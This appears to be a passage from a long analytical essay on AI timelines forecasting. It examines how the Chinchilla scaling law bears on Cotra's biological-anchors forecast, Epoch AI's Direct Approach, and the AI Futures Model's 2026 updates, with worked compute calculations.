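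The compute saved by switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers grew with scale. The saving was about eightfold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and extrapolating to 2023 budgets gives 352-fold. Together, this switch and the move to the Chinchilla ratio, whose benefit also grows with scale, account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains in the reconstruction, measured in orders of magnitude.

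If this is right, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from developers using the same few inventions at ever larger scales. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, the same series of models improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but notes that the experiments were very small and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. It also thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

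The exponent matters most if spending levels off. Suppose spending grows by only 3 percent a year and a dollar buys 35 percent more compute each year, the hardware figure Crox used. If software still improves threefold a year, raising the compute requirement by an order of magnitude delays the forecast by 1.6 years. If software progress stops when spending levels off, the delay is seven years, and an increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude delays the forecast by more than 17.

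*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds a delay of similar size using a different method. It models the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, which had been doubling every seven months, and links that trend to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's compute projections, agents that can complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend implies.

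## Why a more efficient training recipe makes the fixed-size forecast later

All the delays above come from Hoffmann and colleagues' discovery of how to get a lower loss from the same compute. This more efficient recipe moves transformative AI later in Cotra's forecast because the forecast fixes the size of the model in advance. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the size represents.

### The 2022 dispute

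The argument began in the discussion under nostalgebraist's post, where Hilton had worked out the tenfold increase in compute. Kokotajlo replied that the Chinchilla result should shorten timelines (the expected wait for transformative AI) because developers now knew how to reach any level of performance with less compute than earlier projections had implied. He added that, in Cotra's model, forecasters should lower their estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs.

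nostalgebraist agreed that the result ought to bring the real date forward, unless developers had trouble finding enough data. The forecast would still move the other way, because its parameter count belongs to a model that takes about as much compute to run as a brain, and a better training recipe does not change that number. In nostalgebraist's words, the forecast is always waiting for its "sufficiently expensive model", however good the cheaper models become in the meantime.

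Hilton thought the shortening effect was small, and the earlier figures support this. A forecast that already includes algorithmic progress should move earlier only if a discovery is bigger than expected. In Cotra's model, the compute needed for a given result halves every 2.5 years, so it would fall by a factor of 1.7 in the two years between the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from the better split at 3.7-fold for 2023 budgets. That is about 2.1 times the expected gain, which would move the forecast earlier by less than a year at Cotra's growth rates.

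In the Alignment Newsletter in July 2022, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that anyone who extrapolates from recent progress should shorten their timelines, unless they had expected an even bigger result. The effect on Cotra's method was less clear. Changing only the data input makes the forecast later, and a forecaster could offset this by choosing a smaller model. But Shah did not think the result had much bearing on the reasons for choosing the original size, so perhaps forecasters should keep the size unchanged and accept the later date.

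In her 2022 update, Cotra kept model size fixed, raised the data requirement and listed the change among her reasons for longer timelines. She considered those reasons, as a group, much weaker than her reasons for shorter timelines.

One commenter on the update was confused that a better way to train models could make the forecast later, since anyone could still train them the old way. Another commenter answered that it depends on the target. Reaching a particular loss takes less compute under the new scaling law. But if the target is a model the size of the brain, and the brain had roughly the best amount of training for its size, then the model needs the best amount too, which is larger under the new law. The first commenter accepted this reasoning but rejected the premise about the brain.

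### One finding, two thresholds

The loss formula can show how far apart the two answers are. Take Cotra's central model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, with the 1.5 × 10^13 data points that it needs in Finnveden's copy of her forecast. If each data point is a token, the old run has only 0.05 tokens per parameter and costs

6 × (3 × 10^14) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP

Training a model of the same size on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × 10^15 tokens and costs

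6 × (3 × 10^14) × (6 × 10^15) = 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP

The fixed-size threshold therefore rises 400-fold. (Cotra's own formula gives higher totals because she assumes more arithmetic for each data point, but the ratio is the same.)

To find the fixed-performance threshold, start with the loss that the old run would reach. Epoch AI's refit of the loss formula puts the part above the unavoidable minimum at

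482.01 / P^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658 = 0.0044 + 0.0316 = 0.0360

Nearly 90 percent of this error comes from limited data. The model is so large for its training set that most of its parameters do little to reduce the loss, and a smaller model trained on more data could reach the same loss with less compute.

At the cheapest split, a times the size term equals b times the data term, as the earlier derivation showed. The size term must therefore make up b/(a + b), or 51.3 percent, of the 0.0360. That leaves 0.01847 for limited size and 0.01756 for limited data. Solving each term for its unknown gives

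P = (482.01 / 0.01847)^(1/0.3478) = 5.0 × 10^12 parameters

D = (2085.43 / 0.01756)^(1/0.3658) = 7.5 × 10^13 tokens

The cost is 6 × P × D, or 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, about a twelfth of the old run's.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data requirement | 3 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 0.036 |
| Same size, 20 tokens per parameter | 3 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^31 | 0.008 |
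| Same loss as the old run, cheapest split | 5.0 × 10^12 | 7.5 × 10^13 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 0.036 |

If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches the fixed-size threshold about two and a half years later and the fixed-performance threshold about one year earlier.

The new brain-sized run takes more compute than the old one, but the last column shows that it also produces a much better model. Under the old recipe, with data growing as the 0.8 power of model size, a developer would need about 4.6 × 10^16 parameters and 2.4 × 10^32 FLOP to reach a loss of 0.008 above the minimum. The new recipe reaches that loss with about a twentieth of the compute. It needs less compute at every loss, and the fixed-size threshold rises only because the forecaster is now estimating the compute for a better model.

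Both shifts depend on how much data the old forecast assumed. The next table shows the same calculation for the three starting laws used earlier.

| Old data requirement | Old run (FLOP) | Same size at 20 tokens per parameter | Same loss, Epoch AI's refit | Same loss, Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^13 (Finnveden's copy) | 2.7 × 10^28 | 400 times more | 12 times less | 71 times less |
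| 1.2 × 10^14 (through GPT-3) | 2.2 × 10^29 | 50 times more | 2.8 times less | 17 times less |
| 6.5 × 10^14 (K = 1,700) | 1.2 × 10^30 | 9 times more | 1.3 times less | 6 times less |

The middle row is probably closest to Cotra's published forecast. In lower rows, the old run has more data for its size, so both corrections are smaller. With the published constants, matching the old run in the first row takes at least 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Under those constants, limited data accounts for more of the error, so adding data saves more compute.

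### How far to trust these figures

These calculations extrapolate far beyond the experiments used to fit the loss formula. The brain-sized model is about 19,000 times larger than the largest model in those experiments, and its 6 × 10^15 training tokens are 12,000 times as many as the longest run used.

The two sets of constants also give different values for the minimum possible loss, 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the refit. This gap of 0.13 is more than three times the 0.036 on which the whole calculation depends. The published formula predicts a total loss of 1.78 for the old run, which is below the refit's minimum for any model. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling: A replication attempt* lists several studies that relied on the faulty constants, including work on the cost of running models and the carbon footprint of training them.

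Even a well-fitted formula could fail at this scale. nostalgebraist pointed out that in the largest Chinchilla experiments, extra compute had begun to lower the loss by less than a straight-line trend predicts. A larger model learns faster and can settle at a lower loss. nostalgebraist suspected that the benefit from faster learning was running out, which would leave only the slower improvement that comes with more data.

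The directions of the two shifts are much more certain than their sizes. The minimum compute needed to reach the old loss cannot rise, whatever the constants, because the old run already reaches it. The fixed-size threshold rises as long as the new law requires more data than the old one for a model of that size.

The run that needs less compute uses five times as many tokens as the old one, so a developer may prefer the oversized model if good data is harder to get than compute. This is the exception nostalgebraist had in mind.

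### What the old threshold was meant to buy

The choice between the two revisions depends on what the old threshold of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP was meant to achieve. If a transformative model needs only the loss that the old run would have reached, the threshold falls to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If it needs the performance of a brain-sized model trained on enough data to make full use of its size, the old threshold was too low, and the corrected threshold is 10^31 FLOP. The old run would have produced a model no better than a well-trained one with 5 × 10^12 parameters, a sixtieth of the intended size.

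The second reading is closer to Cotra's intention, since she meant her data law to estimate how much training a model of a given size needs to perform well. It also gives a reason to fix the size. In the loss formula, adding either parameters or data barely helps a model that is short of the other, so a parameter count corresponds to a level of performance only when the model has enough data for its size.

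According to the refit, no model with fewer than 5.6 × 10^13 parameters could match the loss of the well-trained brain-sized model in the table, even with unlimited data. A model a third the size of the brain-sized one could match it, but only with 11 times the data and almost four times the compute. A model with as few as 7 × 10^11 parameters could reach the old run's loss given enough data, so that loss is not tied to brain size in the same way.

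A forecaster can defend the higher threshold by saying that transformative AI requires abilities that a well-trained model of 3 × 10^14 parameters has and smaller models lack. But this argument starts with a model size and derives the required performance from it, when one would normally start with a task and ask how large a model it requires. Only the comparison with the brain, and nothing in the scaling experiments, connects a loss of 0.008 above the minimum with the ability to transform an economy.

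### Whether brain-scale computation marks ability

Cotra starts from the brain's computation because computation can be compared across designs as different as conventional programs and neural networks. She then derives the parameter count from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks.

That ratio describes the networks engineers have built so far. As Cotra notes, a program can do a great deal of arithmetic with very few learned parameters. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, learned only the weights that its designers had not set themselves in the formula that scored positions. By contrast, a mixture-of-experts model such as Google's GShard has a huge number of parameters and does relatively little arithmetic for each. So even if brain-scale computation is necessary, 3 × 10^14 parameters might not be.

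The argument for treating the brain's computation as a sign of ability is that brains use a lot of energy, so evolution would probably not have kept so much brain tissue if much less could do the same job. The human brain is also the only working example of the abilities in question. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known critic of this reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that he rejects the method and expects AI sooner than Cotra did. Evolution and human researchers search for designs in very different ways, so the amount of hardware evolution ended up with may be a poor guide to how much researchers will need.

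The Chinchilla experiment is evidence against using arithmetic per token as a measure of ability. Gopher does four times as much arithmetic per token as Chinchilla, which brings it closer to the brain, but Chinchilla performs better. The measure ranks the two models in the wrong order because Chinchilla was trained on much more data for its size. It could still be a fair guide among models with the same ratio of data to parameters, but then the forecaster has to know the brain's ratio as well as its size.

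The required size also depends on the job the model must do. When Cotra wrote the report, she imagined a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in AI research, because the resulting systems would speed up everything else. She expected a model for this narrower job to be appreciably smaller, so she lowered the required size without changing her estimate of the brain.

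### Whether the brain is trained near its optimum

The reply to the confused commenter assumed that the brain has about the right amount of training for its size, but others in the discussion doubted this. An animal can double its training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and biology puts hard limits on both. The Chinchilla law assumes that data is limited only by the compute needed to process it. If extra experience is harder for an animal to get than extra brain tissue, evolution would have made the brain larger than it would be under the compute-optimal split between size and data. A much smaller network trained on more data could then match a person.

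It would probably be a coincidence if the human brain exactly matched the Chinchilla optimum, because natural selection did not specifically favour minimising the product of brain size and learning time. A longer childhood gives an animal more time to die before it reproduces, while a larger brain mainly uses more energy. For a developer, doubling the model size adds the same amount of compute as doubling the data.

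The brain's distance from that optimum is much harder to measure because it depends on what counts as a data point. A person takes in perhaps a few billion words of language while growing up. With 3 × 10^14 parameters, that is about 0.00001 words per parameter, roughly two million times below the Chinchilla ratio. But people also learn by seeing, hearing and touching. One commenter put this input at a million bits a second, or 10^15 bits over the first 32 years of life, which is about 3 bits per parameter. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, so 20 tokens carry up to about 300 bits. By that count the brain is only about 100 times below the Chinchilla ratio, although much sensory input is repetitive.

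Changing the unit of data changes the coefficient K but not the data exponent α, so two systems with the same exponent can have completely different ideal ratios of data to parameters. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies to transformers trained on web text, and nobody knows the equivalent for neurons.

Another commenter argued that the objection counts the wrong training. A newborn's brain already contains the results of evolution, much as a pretrained network contains the results of earlier training. If those hundreds of millions of years of evolution count as training data, the brain's size was limited during evolution and would be too small for the amount of data it has had. A developer might then do better with a larger model.

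The main problem with this reply is that genes can carry little information. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, and the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, or only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Most of what the synapses store must therefore come from experience. Still, a short genome could specify a very good way of learning, which might greatly reduce the data needed. In that case, biological learning follows a different scaling law, and the Chinchilla ratio doesn't show whether the brain is over- or undertrained.

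Another argument for requiring a brain-sized model concerns learning speed. A small model trained for longer may match a large one on everything both have practised, but the large one may learn new things from fewer examples. Someone who thinks quick learning is central to human intelligence will not accept the small model as a substitute, however low its loss.

The loss formula gives this defence little support. In the refit, limited data accounts for 0.71 of the loss for a model trained from scratch on 3 billion tokens. Increasing the model's size from 5 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^14 parameters lowers the loss by only 0.014. But the formula describes learning from scratch, and the relevant skill is learning something new after extensive training, which none of these experiments measured.

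Cotra originally thought that a transformative model would need this skill. By 2022 she had concluded that the first such models could probably manage without it, as long as they were good enough at AI research. That conclusion removes much of the reason for assuming a brain-sized model when forecasting the first transformative systems, although it doesn't settle how large a model would have to be to learn as people do.

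The premise that the brain is near its optimum looks weak. The evidence gives forecasters no particular reason to pair the brain's size with the Chinchilla amount of data, although it does not establish that the brain is undertrained.

### Reading the forecast as a bound

A reader can use Cotra's forecast without believing that anyone will train the model it describes. Karnofsky argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that the method is most useful for judging which dates would be surprising. He contrasts it with a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra's forecast leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter.

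Karnofsky thinks developers are unlikely to create transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks, the process whose cost the forecast estimates. He expects narrow systems to prove useful, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work, with no single "master run" that produces the decisive model. But if developers could afford even the trial-and-error method by a certain year, it would be mildly surprising if they had found no way to create transformative AI by then.

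On this basis he puts the chance of transformative AI at 50 percent by 2060, about two thirds by 2100 and at least 10 percent by 2036. He could sympathise with estimates from 25 to 75 percent for 2060. He would normally translate "mildly surprised" into 60 or 65 percent, but he lowered his own 2060 figure because he thinks a claim of this kind carries some burden of proof.

If the forecast sets an upper bound on the compute required, the Chinchilla result should not raise it. The bound is the cost of the cheapest recipe that forecasters expect to work:

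upper bound = the smallest of C1, C2, C3, ...

Each C is the compute that one recipe requires. Adding a recipe to the list can only lower the smallest C or leave it unchanged. The commenter who said that developers could go on using the old scaling law made this point. Changing α in Cotra's formula while keeping the size fixed breaks this rule, because it replaces the old recipe with one that requires more compute.

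Cotra's definitions also support the lower figure. Her anchors are estimates of the minimum compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Developers in 2020 could have trained smaller models on more data without inventing anything new, so the Chinchilla paper could change estimates of that minimum but not the minimum itself.

Those estimates should rise only if the forecaster comes to doubt that the old recipe would have worked. The Chinchilla paper described a better recipe, but it also showed that large models trained on little data perform worse than they could, so a forecaster who had expected the old brain-sized run to be transformative might now doubt it. The bound would then rise to the least compute required by any recipe the forecaster still trusts, perhaps 10^31 FLOP. The forecaster should be able to say which ability the old run would have lacked.

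The choice affects the dates Karnofsky gives. Raising the medium horizon requirement by 2.5 orders of magnitude moves the year it becomes affordable from about 2044 to 2062, so a reader who accepts the fixed-size revision has less reason to be surprised if 2060 passes without transformative AI. The estimate for 2100 is less sensitive to the choice because it rests partly on the evolution anchor, which does not use the data exponent.

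A bound on compute does not bound the date, because arranging practice at the crucial tasks may be harder than obtaining hardware. Karnofsky adds that even large amounts of trial and error might never teach some of these tasks. This concern is more serious under the more efficient recipe, which saves compute by using more data. In the worked example, the bound on compute falls to a twelfth of its original value while the number of tokens rises fivefold.

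Yudkowsky's reasoning for expecting earlier AI was similarly one-sided. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that either current methods would succeed quickly, or they would take until the 2050s and researchers would discover something better before then. Either way, AI would arrive before Cotra's date. According to the retrospective, no new paradigm had appeared by February 2026, but existing methods had advanced fast enough to make the earlier dates look right anyway.

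### When a fixed-size threshold keeps its meaning

A higher data requirement makes transformative AI later only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The ability in question needs a model of about the chosen size. Smaller models must be unable to reach it, or must need more total compute to do so. Raising the data requirement of a model that is larger than necessary changes the price of that model and nothing else.
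2. The old and new data laws aim at the same standard of training. If the old law described a poorly trained model and the new one describes a well-trained model, part of the increase pays for better performance. It counts as a delay only if transformative AI needs that performance.
3. The brain is large because its abilities require it, and not because evolution found extra tissue cheaper than extra experience. Alternatively, size brings some benefit that longer training cannot replace, such as faster learning, and the transformative job depends on that benefit.
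4. The future model has roughly the same ratio of computation to parameters as the networks from which forecasters took the scaling law. Otherwise a brain-sized amount of computation no longer implies a particular number of parameters, and the data law has nothing definite to act on.
5. Developers have no cheaper route to the same ability. If they have one, they will probably take it first, and its cost determines the date.

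The second condition is the easiest to check. The 2020 forecast does not clearly meet it, because Cotra combined answers to several questions about training into one exponent, 0.8. The first and third conditions depend on facts about intelligence that we cannot learn from scaling experiments.

If only the fourth condition holds, the threshold still gives the year when a developer could afford to train, with a full allowance of data, a model that uses about as much compute to run as a human brain. A higher data exponent pushes that year back, but a model that needs less compute to run might be transformative long before then.

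## A forecast that fixes performance instead of size

A forecaster who fixes how well a transformative model must perform does not have to guess its size. The most developed forecast of this kind is Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu built on the Chinchilla loss formula in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). They measure performance by how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read to tell that no human wrote it.

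The method assumes that if experts cannot tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model is at least as competent as that person. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell from another grandmaster. Nearly all games are shorter than that, so the program probably plays at least as well as a grandmaster. But a program can also play Go superbly in a style nobody would mistake for human, so competence doesn't require imitation. Imitation may therefore be harder than the job, and the compute needed to imitate a skilled person is an upper bound on the compute needed to do the job.

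### From loss to a length of text

The part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum, R = L − E, arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the average amount of evidence a judge gets from one token of human text when trying to tell whether a human or the model wrote it.

Suppose an ideal judge knows exactly how likely a human and the model are to write each token. The judge starts at even odds, updates after every token by Bayes' rule, and stops on reaching 90 percent confidence either way. That is odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of nine is 2.20. The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average net evidence at that point is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. Each token supplies R, so the average number of tokens needed is

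k = 1.76 / R

Real experts are slower. Barnett and Besiroglu multiply k by a human slowdown factor:

k = slowdown × 1.76 / R

A slowdown of 50 could mean that people give each clue a fiftieth of its proper weight or that they notice only one clue in fifty, and the average result is the same either way. Nobody had measured the factor, so Epoch AI polled its own staff and settled on a median of 53.1, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest measuring it by having volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown.

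### A worked example

With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give

R = 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 = 0.083 + 0.163 = 0.247

An ideal judge would identify Chinchilla after about 7 tokens and a typical expert after about 380, or nearly 300 words.

The forecast runs this calculation backwards. Epoch AI thinks that a model able to write convincing scientific work would probably be transformative, and it puts the average paper at about 5,600 tokens. For an expert to need that much text,

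R = 53.1 × 1.76 / 5,600 = 0.0167

which is about a fifteenth of Chinchilla's figure. At the cheapest split between size and data, the size term makes up b/(a + b) of R and the data term a/(a + b), so

P = (A × (a + b) / (b × R))^(1/a) = 8.3 × 10^13 parameters

D = (B × (a + b) / (a × R))^(1/b) = 4.1 × 10^16 tokens

Training this model takes 6 × P × D, or 2.1 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI's default assumptions use a required length ranging from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, which raises the threshold to about 10^35 FLOP.

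Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI then lowers each estimate by shrinking its distance from 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, to five sevenths as many orders of magnitude. That would reduce the threshold in the 5,600-token example to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. After adding projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, Epoch AI's model gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and an 85 percent chance by 2050. Epoch AI presents these dates as an illustration of what extrapolating trends implies, not as its authors' overall view.

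### Where the loss exponents enter

Multiplying the expressions for P and D shows how the threshold depends on the required length:

C ∝ (k / slowdown)^(1/a + 1/b)

With the published constants, the power 1/a + 1/b is 6.5. Doubling the length of text that must pass as human therefore takes about 90 times as much compute, and a tenfold increase takes about three million times as much. The relationship between compute and k is a straight line only on logarithmic axes, though Barnett and Besiroglu describe it as linear.

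The data exponent, α = a/b, does not determine this threshold. If the loss exponents a and b are both 0.30, or both 0.36, α is 1. But starting from an R of 0.157 at Chinchilla's budget, reaching 0.0167 takes 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP in the first case and 1.5 × 10^29 in the second. The data exponent can also change without moving the threshold. Loss exponents of 0.321 and 0.401 give an α of 0.8, and two exponents of 0.3565 give an α of 1, but 1/a + 1/b is 5.6 for both pairs. If both laws agree on the loss at today's budget, the revision that raised Cotra's threshold does not change this one, only how a developer should divide the compute.

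A more efficient training recipe lowers this threshold, as it does any fixed-performance threshold. Suppose a developer scales up GPT-3 by Kaplan and colleagues' rule, with an α of 0.37, and Epoch AI's refit describes the loss correctly. Reaching an R of 0.0167 then takes about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. With the compute-optimal split between parameters and data, it takes 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, about 2,800 times less.

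### The effect of the corrected fit

The Direct Approach used the faulty published constants, and Epoch AI's refit changes the worked example considerably.

| | Published constants | Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss exponents a and b | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.348 and 0.366 |
| α | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| R for Chinchilla | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Text an expert needs to identify Chinchilla | 380 tokens | 600 tokens |
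| Threshold for 5,600 tokens | 2.1 × 10^31 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Threshold for 21,000 tokens | 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^32 FLOP |

The threshold for a paper-length text falls by a factor of about 120. Measured in orders of magnitude, a little over half of this reduction comes from the refit's higher value of E, which leaves Chinchilla with less error to remove. The rest comes from the larger loss exponents, mainly b, which makes the error fall faster as data is added.

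In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis ran Epoch AI's forecasting code with both sets of constants and found a shift in the same direction.

| | Published constants | Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|
| Median compute required, to the nearest order of magnitude | 10^36 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2054 | 2044 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
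| Probability by 2100 | 83% | 89% |

Convergence Analysis warned that the code did not fully match Epoch AI's interactive model, probably because the two used different estimates of the slowdown and the required length. The code's results therefore indicate the direction and rough size of the change but do not replace the published forecast. Restoring the five training runs that the refit had excluded moved the dates even earlier.

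This correction would also lower a fixed-size threshold, though for a different reason. It reduces α, which cuts the compute-optimal amount of data for Cotra's central model about 50-fold. The change from 0.8 to 1, by contrast, does not move the two kinds of threshold in the same direction.

The guesses about human judges matter at least as much as the fit. In the worked example with published constants, lowering the slowdown from its 85th to its 15th percentile raises the threshold from 3 × 10^26 to 10^36 FLOP. Convergence Analysis tried different inputs in the interactive model, which then gave a median date of 2033. Changing the 80 percent range for the slowdown from about 7–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039, and a range of 2–5 moved it to 2076. Making the required text ten times longer moved it to 2057.

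Epoch AI probably exaggerates the uncertainty in the loss exponents by drawing a and b from separate normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Lowering b alone by one standard deviation raises the paper-length threshold to 8 × 10^34 FLOP, and raising it by the same amount lowers the threshold to 6 × 10^28 FLOP. But with b at 0.23 and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 2.43 instead of 1.94, so it no longer fits the experiments. Changing α while keeping K fixed causes the same problem, because the revised law still has to match what researchers have already measured.

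### Whether the irreducible loss is right

The threshold depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers. The paper-length example requires R to be 0.0167, but the two fits' estimates of E differ by nearly eight times that. The refit's standard error for E, 0.03, is also larger than R. Researchers can therefore measure a model's total loss precisely and still not know how much of it a better model could remove.

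When Barnett presented the method online, one commenter objected that E is only the lowest loss that a particular type of network and training method can reach on a particular collection of text. Another design could have a different limit, and there is no reason for the limit on internet text to match the limit on scientific papers. The commenter also doubted that imitating existing papers would produce important new ones, which by definition go beyond earlier work.

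Barnett accepted the description of E but defended its use, arguing that if a type of network is flexible enough, its lowest possible loss should approach the true unpredictability of the text. Barnett conceded that current models probably would not reach that limit, partly because they can use only a limited amount of preceding text. The Chinchilla constants were the best available, and better measurements on scientific text could replace them. Barnett also pointed out that language models already wrote original poems, which suggested that they learn the skills behind human writing and do more than repeat it.

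The reply is a better justification for the idea than for the numbers. Suppose the lowest loss a transformer can reach is 0.02 above the true unpredictability of the text, a gap too small for current experiments to detect. An expert with a slowdown of 53.1 would then identify even an infinitely large, perfectly trained transformer after about 4,700 tokens, which is less than the length of an average paper. No amount of compute would be enough, although the formula gives a threshold of 10^31 FLOP or less.

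The loss also gives only the rate at which evidence builds up when the judge reads human text. When the judge reads the model's writing, the rate depends on how often the model writes things a human would not, and it can be higher or lower than the rate for human text. The two rates need not shrink together as models improve.

### Whether the law holds far outside its data

The refit's paper-length threshold implies a model with 4.6 × 10^13 parameters trained on 6 × 10^14 tokens. The model would have about 3,000 times as many parameters as the largest one in the Chinchilla experiments, and would train on more than 1,000 times as many tokens as the longest run. With the published constants, it would train on about 80,000 times as many tokens as that run. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the form of the law, as well as its constants, may be wrong at such scales.

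They make two other assumptions that matter more for long texts than for short ones. They assume the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text, although a word in a paper's conclusion may depend on a definition many pages earlier. They also assume the slowdown is constant across models. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be easier for people to notice, such as an argument that contradicts itself, or harder, such as a slightly unusual choice of words. Their proposed experiment would also test this assumption by comparing judges' speed on different models.

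Forecasters can test this method in ways they cannot test Cotra's. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest predicting the compute needed to imitate human play at noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then comparing the predictions with the compute it took to master those games. They had not run any such test when they published.

### From loss to ability

Even a correct forecast of loss is useful only if loss tracks what a model can do. There is good evidence that it generally does. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models with the same loss tended to perform equally well on other tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. This supports fixing performance, since it suggests that the split between size and data matters mainly through its effect on loss.

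Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Lourie and colleagues re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth relationship for predicting larger models' performance from that of smaller ones in only 18, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance either fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.

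The text used to measure loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code. A forecast based on loss therefore has to specify the text, and a law fitted to web text may be a poor guide to scientific ability.

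Experimental details can also change the pattern. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, showed an irregular trend in one research project and a clean one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Some irregularity may come from limited data. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared when the range was wider. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects and think better techniques may make such predictions more reliable, so the 39 percent figure is not a fixed property of language models.

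These results weaken the Direct Approach less than the percentage suggests, because the method assumes only that a model that imitates experts almost perfectly has their abilities. Ability need not improve smoothly as loss falls. The weakness in this assumption is that the imitation need only be almost perfect. A paper can be convincing for 5,600 tokens and still report an experiment that would not work, and an expert who only reads it may not notice. If the judge can also run the experiment, the slowdown is much smaller and the compute threshold much higher. In the worked example with published constants, reducing the slowdown from 53 to 10 multiplies the threshold by more than 50,000.

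### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The AI Futures Model avoids the loss formula by starting from what AI systems can already do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced it to predict a series of milestones, beginning with the Automated Coder. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

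The original version used time horizons, which the AI evaluation organisation METR measures on software tasks. An AI's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80 percent of the time. The forecaster chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would need and estimates how much effective compute would be needed to reach it.

Three inputs largely determine the date: the required horizon, the current doubling time, and whether later doublings come faster. If the horizon starts at one hour and must reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, it has to double 11 times. That takes five years at 5.5 months per doubling and 3.7 years at four months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it takes 2.3 years. Under that assumption, even an infinite horizon arrives within 3.3 years, so the required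 horizon has little effect on the date. One user of the December 2025 version set every doubling to be equally hard and got an Automated Coder not until 2042.

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, changed two of these inputs in April. He shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of faster recent progress, and reduced the required horizon from three years to one because of the coding ability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Together with new data, these changes moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

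By August, the team saw large weaknesses in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the milestone, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading AI companies. All three methods gave similar dates.

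They give uplift the most weight. In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that it would have to reach 20, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median figure, adds less than four months. Using a doubling time of 3.6 months, which AI Futures Project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, shortens the original 21 months by about six. The forecast is now more sensitive to the measured rate of progress than to the required level of uplift.

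In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

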